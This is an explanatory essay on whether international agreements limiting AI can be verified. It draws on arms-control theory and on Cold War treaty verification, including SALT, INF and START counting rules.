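# Whether international governance of AI is feasible when AI is intangible and general-purpose

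## What would an international agreement on AI govern, and why might it fail?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, institutions and commitments that states share about building and using AI systems. It can be bilateral, between two states, or multilateral, among several. The demand for it comes from dangers that cross borders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, current AI systems can supply laboratory instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and criminals and state-linked attackers already use them in cyber operations. A government that restrains only its own developers does little to reduce such dangers if developers elsewhere carry on, and it risks falling behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)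 adds that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same.

Many who doubt that states could make such an agreement work point out that an AI model is a file, which anyone who holds it can copy and hide, and that the same model can be used in medicine, commerce and war. How much these two facts would hinder an agreement depends on how people make and run models.

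### From chips to weights

Developers first collect and clean data (text, images, sound or computer code), much of it from the internet. During pre-training, specialised chips then run a learning program over billions or trillions of examples. The model is a network of simple processing nodes, and the strength of each connection between two nodes is a number called a model weight. When the network gets an example wrong, the learning program adjusts the weights. After weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the network can write, translate or program. The weights and the program that runs them make up a usable model. Post-training then refines the weights for particular uses, with less computing and more human labour. The resources for developing a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Running the finished model, for instance to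 answer a question, is called inference. Engineers measure compute, the processing that chips do, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step.

The chips, the buildings that house them, the cooling equipment and the electricity supply are physical. The data, the algorithms (the procedures for learning) and the weights are information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference makes chips easier to govern. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others. An authority can detect large collections of chips, count them and deny them to a buyer, and a small number of firms dominate key steps of their production.

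Hardware matters most during training, since a copy of the finished weights runs on far fewer chips than it took to produce them. Newer techniques have also made training less dependent on large clusters of chips. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher"; the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models this way for about $10,000, excluding the cost of pre-training. Other methods spread a training run over several data centres. However, "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute each time they are used, so chips now matter more after training than they once did.

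### Two properties, two difficulties

AI model weights are intangible because they exist as information, which people can copy and send without moving any object. A treaty can oblige a state to destroy 100 missiles while inspectors watch, but inspectors who watch a state delete a file learn nothing about other copies. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the weights after putting them online for anyone to download.

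A general-purpose technology is one used across most of the economy and the armed forces, such as electricity or computing. Dual use is a weaker condition, requiring only that a technology have both civilian and military applications. Chlorine is dual use but not general-purpose, because most offices don't need it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also applies "general-purpose" to a single model that performs many kinds of task. In practice the two senses overlap, because people in almost every trade use such models.

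Intangibility and generality are separate properties. The blueprint of a nuclear warhead is intangible but has one purpose, while electricity has countless purposes but comes from power stations that anyone can see. Intangibility makes a technology hard for inspectors to find, and it is even harder for them to know that they have found all of it. Generality causes trouble even after they have found it. The same cluster of chips may be training a model to discover drugs or to choose military targets, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell which may see trade and military secrets. A state that gives up the model also loses its medical uses along with its military ones. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* particularly emphasizes generality in rejecting the comparison between AI and nuclear technology.

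### From shared science to prohibition

The weakest form of agreement on AI commits states to assess the evidence together, without limiting anything they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an example. More than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel, and no government has to stop a project to take part.

States can also notify each other of dangerous incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this purpose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

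Common standards are more demanding because they regulate how developers work. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test future frontier models (the most capable models) for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before wide release. Under a declaration rule, states must report training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, but may continue them. Sastry and colleagues discuss two measures that would support such a rule, compulsory reports from developers and cloud providers and an international register of AI chips.

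An agreement could prohibit AI development above the compute threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered draft text for a worldwide moratorium of this kind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that progress would continue even under a cap set below common practice, because better data and algorithms raise what a given amount of compute can achieve. The strictest option is a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft articles under which major governments would stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses human abilities, though according to the paper, the provisions would probably be split among several agreements in practice.

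In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) distinguish three components of an AI agreement: the rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance. A cap on what a rival may train requires technical checks, while a joint scientific report requires almost none.

An agreement can have many or few members, however strict it is. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, cites older political science work to argue that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. This favours a bilateral deal between the two leading AI powers. However, states outside a narrow deal can undermine it. Finke considers a deal in which the NATO countries and China cap training compute while some less capable states stay out. An outsider with enough chips could catch up quickly,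 since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice. Near-universal treaties leave fewer outsiders. The usual model is the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, but its parties could give up those chemicals and still have refrigerators.

### Verification and its two nuclear forms

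Parties to an agreement use verification to judge whether the others are keeping it. For AI, Baker and colleagues divide this task into checking that a state's declarations about its large-scale computing are true and checking that they leave nothing out, such as a hidden data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) addresses three narrower goals: locating AI chips, confirming that a known set of chips is not running a large training job, and confirming that the results of safety tests are genuine.

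Nuclear diplomacy produced two main forms of verification, and Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, observes that writers on AI often move between them without noticing. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and other checks, known as safeguards, to verify that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Its inspectors aim to detect in good time whether the government has diverted enough material to matter for a weapon. In the second, two rival states agree on a limit, for instance on a class of missile, and each checks that the other complies. The methods range from remote sensors to inspectors stationed permanently at a factory gate. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, reports that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile plant, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian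 inspectors checked the output of a plant in Utah.

IAEA inspectors work for an international agency and look for any diversion from peaceful use. In arms control, inspectors work for an adversary that would welcome any secrets they find, and the inspected state may lawfully own much of what they count. A cap on training runs between the United States and China would combine the difficulties of both, because a rival's inspectors would be inside commercial buildings that do mostly civilian work.

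### The sceptical argument

The case against binding agreements, of which Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, gives a recent version, moves from the properties of AI to the behaviour of states:

1. Outsiders cannot count or see the thing that the agreement limits, or separate it from lawful use.
2. The parties therefore cannot verify limits on it.
3. Rivals do not keep limits that they cannot verify.

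If all these premises are true, rivals will not comply with limits on AI. Weaker agreements would still be possible, because governments can share scientific findings or warn each other of accidents without counting anyone's models.

The claim about counting, seeing and separating conflates intangibility with generality. Outsiders cannot count or see weights because weights are intangible, and they cannot separate them from lawful use because a model is general-purpose. An agreement might limit training compute instead, in which case the part about counting and seeing looks doubtful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that advanced chips, like nuclear material, are quantifiable, expensive to produce and dependent on a concentrated supply chain. But chips are no easier than weights to separate from lawful use, so regulating hardware instead of models addresses the problem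 of intangibility much better than the problem of generality.

Inspectors might not need to observe an AI system itself to verify an agreement, because they might learn of a breach from people. Baker and colleagues list whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, alongside devices built into chips or attached to them. They also say that it is unclear how effective the human methods are, and that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, so sceptics have a fair point about verification today. Baker (2023) had already acknowledged in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that verification problems might make agreements infeasible even where states agreed on the rules.

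It is widely accepted in arms control that rivals do not keep agreements they cannot verify. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an agreement is "only as strong as its ability to verify compliance", and the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe base their theory of arms control on how easily states can check a technology without compromising their own security. Finke expects that fear for their reputation would be signatories' main reason to comply where they cannot physically halt each other's work, but a violation damages a state's reputation only if others discover it.

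Another reason for doubt does not depend on the three premises. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If that pattern holds for AI, even perfect inspection would not be enough to get major powers to restrict it. Panda likewise judges that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, though the available technology also set limits.

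### Four tests for any proposed limit

Technical and political obstacles are easy to confuse, so it helps to ask four separate questions about each proposal. The first is whether the parties can define what they are limiting. A compute threshold gives them a number, but they still have to decide what counts toward it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of existing proposals, describes a dispute over whether to count only pre-training or also later refinement and use. Even a precise definition can miss its purpose. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a developer stayed below some number of operations does not show that the rule addresses the danger that prompted it.

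An agreement may fail if the parties can't detect a breach before the cheat gains a decisive lead. Detection depends partly on how large a breach has to be. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as this threshold falls, hidden facilities become harder to find, because small ones resemble ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to search. The time available for detection may also shrink as a pause continues. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Neither trains stronger models during the pause, but both keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a party that secretly resumes training can advance. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but only 5.74 months if it cheats two years later.

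Those under inspection may not tolerate the checks, because the access that reveals cheating may also reveal secrets that an adversary can exploit. This problem is known as the transparency–security trade-off. An AI developer's secrets include its model weights, training data and code. An article in Lawfare describes a possible cryptographic solution, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that it used the right program and data, while disclosing only the result. The inspected state would have to reveal far less than it does in an in-person inspection.

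An agreement can fail if either party gains more by breaking it than by keeping it. In Gan's model, both governments benefit from a pause, mainly through a lower risk of catastrophe, but each is tempted to advance in secret and must spend resources monitoring the other. They can sustain cooperation as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either of them gains from the pause. As the time available to respond shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, and in Gan's example the cost exceeds the gain after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, and they count the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets lost through it, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Even when the gain from a pause exceeds the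 cost of monitoring, a race remains a stable outcome in the model because neither government gains by stopping alone, and inspections cannot change that.

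## Why do states seldom agree to limit a military technology?

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, largely without agreed limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two rivals could in principle negotiate the settlement that an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A government can dispel that fear by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they want, and the explanation doesn't account for why governments refuse to do so.

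### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is the transparency–security trade-off, which they set out in a model of bargaining between two states. One state could arm. The other can watch it, offer it concessions for not arming, or respond with force or weapons of its own. In each period the first state decides whether to try for a new weapon in secret. The attempt costs k and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the other state still detects it with probability d, which rises as inspectors get more access. Let S be the total that the two states save by having a deal, which is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Let G be how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

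[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

The left side is the reward a cheating state would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. The right side is the expected gain from trying to cheat, minus its cost. A treaty therefore needs better detection when the weapon is quick to build or decisive in war. For the same reason, a treaty that allows a state no nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than one that allows it a hundred, since a few secret warheads matter more under a total ban.

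Call the lowest value of d that deters cheating L. Access also gives the watching state information it could use in a war or an arms race, and beyond some level, M, that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if

L ≤ M

Suppose that deterring cheating requires a 70% chance of detecting it, but the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance. No inspection scheme will then satisfy both sides. If a state's own satellites and spies already provide a 70% chance of detection, the parties don't need inspectors. And if inspectors would learn nothing of military use beyond whether the other side is complying, the model implies that a deal is always available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

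What the parties choose to limit affects how intrusive inspections must be and how many secrets they could expose. Factories that produce the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large and few, whereas turning that material into a bomb is small-scale work that could be done at many military bases. A ban on only the bomb-making would need far more intrusive inspections, at places with far more secrets.

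### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an example of L exceeding M. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards, so the United States could not rely on its own intelligence. The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the ones where Saddam Hussein was most vulnerable. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and the security service that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Nearly all of Iraq's obstruction of inspectors took place at sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.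 Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. Their evidence explains well why Iraq refused access, but it doesn't establish that the United States would have left a disarmed Saddam in power.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 capped the tonnage and guns of large warships but did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, but that mattered little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that heavy armour, large guns and advanced engines made a warship easy to tell from a merchant ship.

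Armies and air forces were harder to limit than navies, because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Limits would have required inspections, and Britain did not want inspectors to see how few military supplies it had. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and might have stopped believing in it if the shortage had become known. The powers therefore reached no agreement on land or air forces. Easy verification had made the naval limits possible, but they ended in the mid-1930s, when political changes in Japan and Germany left those governments unwilling to keep them.

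Negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s eased the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections, and American negotiators devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

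Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in history, though it did not necessarily cause all of that spending. They expect the trade-off to be milder between open societies, about which outsiders already know a great deal, and wherever better sensors reduce the need for visits. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state had complied could in principle remove the trade-off, if both sides trusted the inspector to be impartial and to keep spies out. Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors on these points.

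The model also assumes that enough access would always expose a cheat. Germany after the First World War gives some reason to doubt this. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the Allied inspections there had worked, but according to Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The Allies told their inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery intended for weapons, but many machines served both purposes, so an inspector could examine one and still not know what it was for. The firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under cover of railway work.

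### What makes a technology hard to check

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited ballistic missiles but not cyber weapons. Instead of treating dual use as a single category, Vaynman and Volpe consider two properties that vary from one technology to another.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical features such as size and shape, and on whether the military and civilian versions are made with the same equipment and processes. Deployment also matters, since a rocket in an underground silo is unlikely to be civilian. So does the speed at which an owner could convert one version into the other, because a slow conversion gives rivals time to notice. When distinguishability is low, the parties need more monitoring, and L rises.

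Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of tasks the technology performs and by the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread. High integration lowers M because inspectors who examine a widely used technology learn about much more than the agreement covers. Other weapons may share its components or sit in the same base, and the factory that makes it may also make valuable commercial products. A visit to a civilian drone factory, for example, could reveal how many military drones the country could build in wartime and which buildings to bomb.

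Vaynman and Volpe score each property as low or high, which gives four combinations. They applied the scheme to 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with since the industrial revolution, from firearms to cyber weapons, and checked their list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 yield 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian versions | Use | Prediction | Episodes | Outcome |
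|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few technical obstacles to agreement | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles from the 1970s; a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection of a few activities | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
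| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreement possible if states use their own intelligence or restrict inspections | 16 | Limits on many conventional weapons, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | No workable agreement | 5 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Nuclear technology shows how an arms control agreement can work even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only inspectors inside can tell what it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but did not mention a wider military risk.

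Agreements on widely used, easily recognised weapons usually kept inspectors out or restricted their movements. In eight cases, states relied entirely on their own intelligence. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections but limited when and where they could take place.

The five episodes that combine low distinguishability with high integration are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They count even the Biological Weapons Convention in favour of their theory, because it has major verification problems. That is generous, because although the convention confirms that verification is hard under these conditions, it also shows that states will sometimes sign an agreement they can't verify. Five episodes are also a small sample, and Vaynman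 and Volpe scored them themselves.

### Two technologies that changed category

The strongest evidence comes from two technologies that changed while the main rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and facilities as the military, so photographs could not distinguish military sites from space sites. The United States asked to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

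By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger to lift heavier loads and still stood on open pads at well-known sites, while long-range missiles had moved into hardened silos. A 1971 American intelligence estimate distinguished the two without difficulty. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed to limits with the Soviet Union in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I).

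The two studies share an author, Jane Vaynman, but explain this success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that satellites had located the sites by 1962, and that the 1971 estimate refers to differences between the rockets, not to better cameras. The explanations are compatible, since observers can use a silo to identify a missile only if they can see the silo. Both changes happened in the same decade, so this case can't show how much each contributed.

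Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s each satellite did one job, and American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without provisions for verification. In the 1970s crewed spaceflight shifted towards space stations and similar craft, which could carry out many kinds of rendezvous in orbit. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Satellites also became part of ordinary military operations and of civilian shipping and surveying.

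The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to offer the Soviet Union a way to check this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because so many ordinary space systems could attack satellites. It also said that the information disclosed through inspections might create an unacceptable risk.

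These dates also help to separate technical from political causes. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that no meaningful agreement can satisfy both the United States, which wants stability, and its rivals, which want to overturn the existing order. Coe and Vaynman respond to this kind of argument that, with good enough monitoring, a hostile rival cannot cheat unnoticed, so its intentions don't matter. In June 1979 the superpowers signed a second missile agreement, SALT II, while their anti-satellite talks were making little progress. In 1987 they banned intermediate-range missiles but again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. The two governments were equally hostile in both sets of talks, so hostility alone cannot explain why they reached agreements on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons.

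Politics may still determine whether talks begin. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, therefore examines why adversaries negotiate at all. Cameron (2020) writes in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow feared challenges to their joint dominance could lead to war, and used arms control partly to contain them. Vaynman and Volpe do not dispute that such motives matter, but hold them constant to isolate the effect of technology. Their theory therefore predicts which agreements are practicable among states that already want one.

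### Does AI belong in the worst combination?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that a military AI system will probably look like a civilian one because any sign of its purpose lies deep in its code. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that governments will fear an inspector who sees the code of one system will learn about many others. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges.

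Vaynman and Volpe's data support this forecast less than they might appear to. The 24 technologies are all complete weapons, or vehicles and delivery systems that carry weapons. The dataset excludes components, logistics, the means of production, and technologies that enable or improve other technologies. Yet Vaynman and Volpe describe AI itself as an enabling technology, which makes it more like the cases they left out than the cases they studied.

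In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe score some of the excluded technologies as examples. They rate semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and states have never agreed to limit any of them. Vaynman and Volpe warn against treating this as further support for the forecast, because states had little to gain from mutual restraint in these technologies and so had little reason to seek agreements. These cases therefore don't show what rivals would do about an enabling technology that frightened them.

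The forecast also treats AI as a single thing. Vaynman and Volpe scored cyber weapons rather than information technology as a whole. An AI agreement would likewise concern a particular application, activity or input, and these may differ in how easily an observer can recognise them. A technology's category can also change. Armed forces made missiles distinguishable by putting them in silos, for reasons unrelated to arms control.

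Negotiators can remove the need to tell military from civilian use by restricting both. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to determine whether a lorry was for the army, but civilians would have lost motoring too. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to computing, where a rule against every use above a certain scale is easier to police than one that permits some large uses and forbids others. Inspectors would have to distinguish large training runs from small ones, but not military from civilian ones. Such a rule makes verification easier by giving up valuable civilian uses. The economic loss may be prohibitive for a technology as widely useful as AI, but governments can weigh it against the danger. The disclosure problem remains if checking the scale of a computation requires access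 to sensitive sites.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for chemical and biological weapons by banning their use in war, which is far easier to observe than their possession. A comparable rule for AI might forbid certain kinds of attack but let states build any system they liked. Other states would watch for the effects of an attack and wouldn't need to see inside any computer, but they could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for an attack that a country can survive and punish. It offers little protection against dangers that arise while a system is still being built, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think many of the gravest dangers of AI would arise then.

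### Weapons that states can do without

Even a limit that states could verify might require them to give up too much. Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that major powers do not restrict a powerful technology without a ready substitute. They argue that the ban on biological weapons is consistent with this claim because nuclear weapons had made biological ones largely redundant, and they cite British analysts who thought that germ warfare would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb.

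They attribute other apparent exceptions to the weakness of the weapons. The Outer Space Treaty restricted the deployment of space weapons but not their development, when the superpowers had largely given up on such weapons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

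The Washington Naval Treaty is a difficult case for this argument, because battleships were central to sea power in 1922 and the leading navies still accepted limits on their size and guns. The paper includes the treaty in its list of arms control treaties but does not discuss it in the text. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that the treaty capped an existing type of ship without stopping naval innovation, and that spending on other arms continued. But if aircraft and smaller ships count as substitutes for battleships, almost any weapon has a substitute, and the argument becomes very hard to refute.

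The intermediate-range missile treaty is a weaker counterexample, because both superpowers kept longer-range missiles that could reach many of the same targets. But it contradicts the paper's broader claim that invasive monitoring of great powers has no precedent. American and Soviet inspectors worked at each other's missile plants under the treaty, and the paper's own list includes the treaty's inspections.

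The difficulty of finding a substitute is still a serious obstacle to limiting AI, because no other technology obviously offers what a government would give up by halting development of more capable models. A cap on future training would let each state keep the models it already had, which might reduce the loss, but only if its leaders believed that their rivals had stopped too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three regimes for the most powerful AI. They consider non-proliferation the most feasible because it has the strongest precedent. A few powers would keep the technology, deny it to others and agree on norms for its use. In return, excluded states would receive some of the economic benefits, for instance by using advanced models remotely. Monitoring would be relatively light, since tracking exports is less intrusive than watching what happens inside a country. But excluded states and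 firms that want to sell to them would try to weaken the controls, and the major powers might overlook violations by friendly states. The powers that kept the technology would also remain free to race each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore think non-proliferation would suffice only if the incentive to take dangerous risks faded as the technology matured. This happened with nuclear weapons, as additional warheads were worth little to either superpower once both could retaliate after a first strike.

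Verified restrictions would bind the leading powers too. Each government might enforce a cap on its own developers, or an international body might have the authority to block large training runs. This would work only if the parties could detect a violation and stop it before it altered the balance of power, and if they expected to be no worse off than before should the agreement collapse. A country that is well ahead has little reason to accept a cap, so the paper suggests that agreement would be easier before anyone gains a large lead. A cap could also backfire by keeping several competitors close to a breakthrough, each with a reason to cheat.

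The third regime, an international monopoly, revives an American proposal of 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that national rivalry would defeat any system based on inspection alone, and proposed that an international authority control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. An equivalent body for AI might control the supply of advanced chips and carry out the most powerful training runs itself, perhaps only after each major power had supplied a digital key. It would not have to judge the purpose of national training runs, because states would lack the hardware for dangerous ones. However, the 1946 plan failed, and any government that captured such a body would gain enormous power.

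Emery-Xu and colleagues do not claim to know which of the three regimes would be most effective. The United States and China would give up least under non-proliferation, which would do little to restrain the competition between them.

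## How did the Cold War powers check limits on each other's weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union began with limits that each could check from outside the other's territory. In 1963 they failed to agree on how many inspections a ban on nuclear tests would need, and inspectors did not enter missile bases until 1988.

### Three inspections or seven

According to a chronology in Time, in 1960 the United States suggested 20 on-site inspections to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and in 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its own offer of three, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, renewed the offer in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, according to an IAEA history of the talks. In early 1963 he was still offering up to three inspections a year, and the Kennedy administration wanted seven.

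The dispute was about underground tests. Foreign instruments could pick up an explosion in the atmosphere or the ocean, but an underground one reached them mainly as seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion pushes rock outwards, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the mixture of waves differs. Seismologists could usually identify a large event from this difference. But the waves from a small event might fade into background noise before they reached a distant station, and then only a visit to the site could settle what had happened. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the US government believed tests below five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, could be concealed.

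Better instruments could reduce the number of unexplained events but could not show how many of the rest needed inspecting. Suppose 100 events a year remained unexplained and one of them was a test. Inspectors choosing at random would find it 7% of the time with seven visits and 3% with three. They could improve their chances by picking the most suspicious events, but no seismologist could say what chance of detection would deter Moscow or satisfy Washington. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore describes both seven and three as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections to require, according to the U.S. State Department's official record of the period, *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

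In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a complete ban. Britain and the United States had already proposed an uninspected ban on tests everywhere except underground, and the three governments negotiated a treaty along those lines within ten days. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. It also let weapons development continue, since both superpowers could move their tests underground. Both did, and the United States kept testing until 1992.

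### Launchers in place of warheads

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Each side checked the other's compliance by "national technical means", which meant its own satellites and other remote sensors. Satellite photographs could show a silo under construction or a submarine in a shipyard, but not how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, so the agreement set no limit on warheads. It also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding launchers from them.

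The agreement counted only launchers, so each side could add firepower without breaking it. Both replaced single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Their warhead totals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the freeze.

SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with part of this problem through a counting rule. Once either side had flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Observers could track test flights from ships, aircraft and ground stations, but could not look inside each silo. The US Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments said they would not undercut it.

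### What inspectors added

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the figures, watched crews destroy the missiles, and could return at short notice. The lists also made satellites more useful, because finding one banned missile outside the declared sites was enough to show a violation, even if the observer didn't know the total.

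Inspectors were stationed at factory gates because the treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but permitted another, the SS-25, which used the same first stage. A factory could have shipped an SS-20 and called it an SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons they emitted. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the pattern of neutrons around them differed.

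The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 applied similar methods to long-range weapons, which the parties were reducing without abolishing them. Inspectors now had to confirm a number above zero, and much of the work depended on counting rules. The treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, counted as ten. If the Soviet Union kept 154 of them, its total was

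154 missiles × 10 warheads = 1,540 warheads

whatever the missiles actually carried. An American analyst could count the silos in satellite photographs and multiply by ten. If each missile really held eight warheads, the treaty figure was 308 too high, which did the United States no harm. The danger was a missile with more than ten, so the treaty gave inspectors the right to look under the nose cones of a sample. It also required each side to share the radio signals that its missiles sent during test flights, which helped the other to judge how many warheads a type could release.

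New START, in force from 2011, counted missile warheads more accurately than before but bomber weapons less accurately. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* gives the limits for each side as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side declared how many warheads its missiles carried, but every bomber counted as one warhead. Sixty bombers able to carry 16 weapons each therefore added 60 to the total, although they could deliver 960. The negotiators accepted this undercount because bombers take hours to arrive, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack, and because their weapons were normally kept in storage, so counting them accurately would have required searching bunkers.

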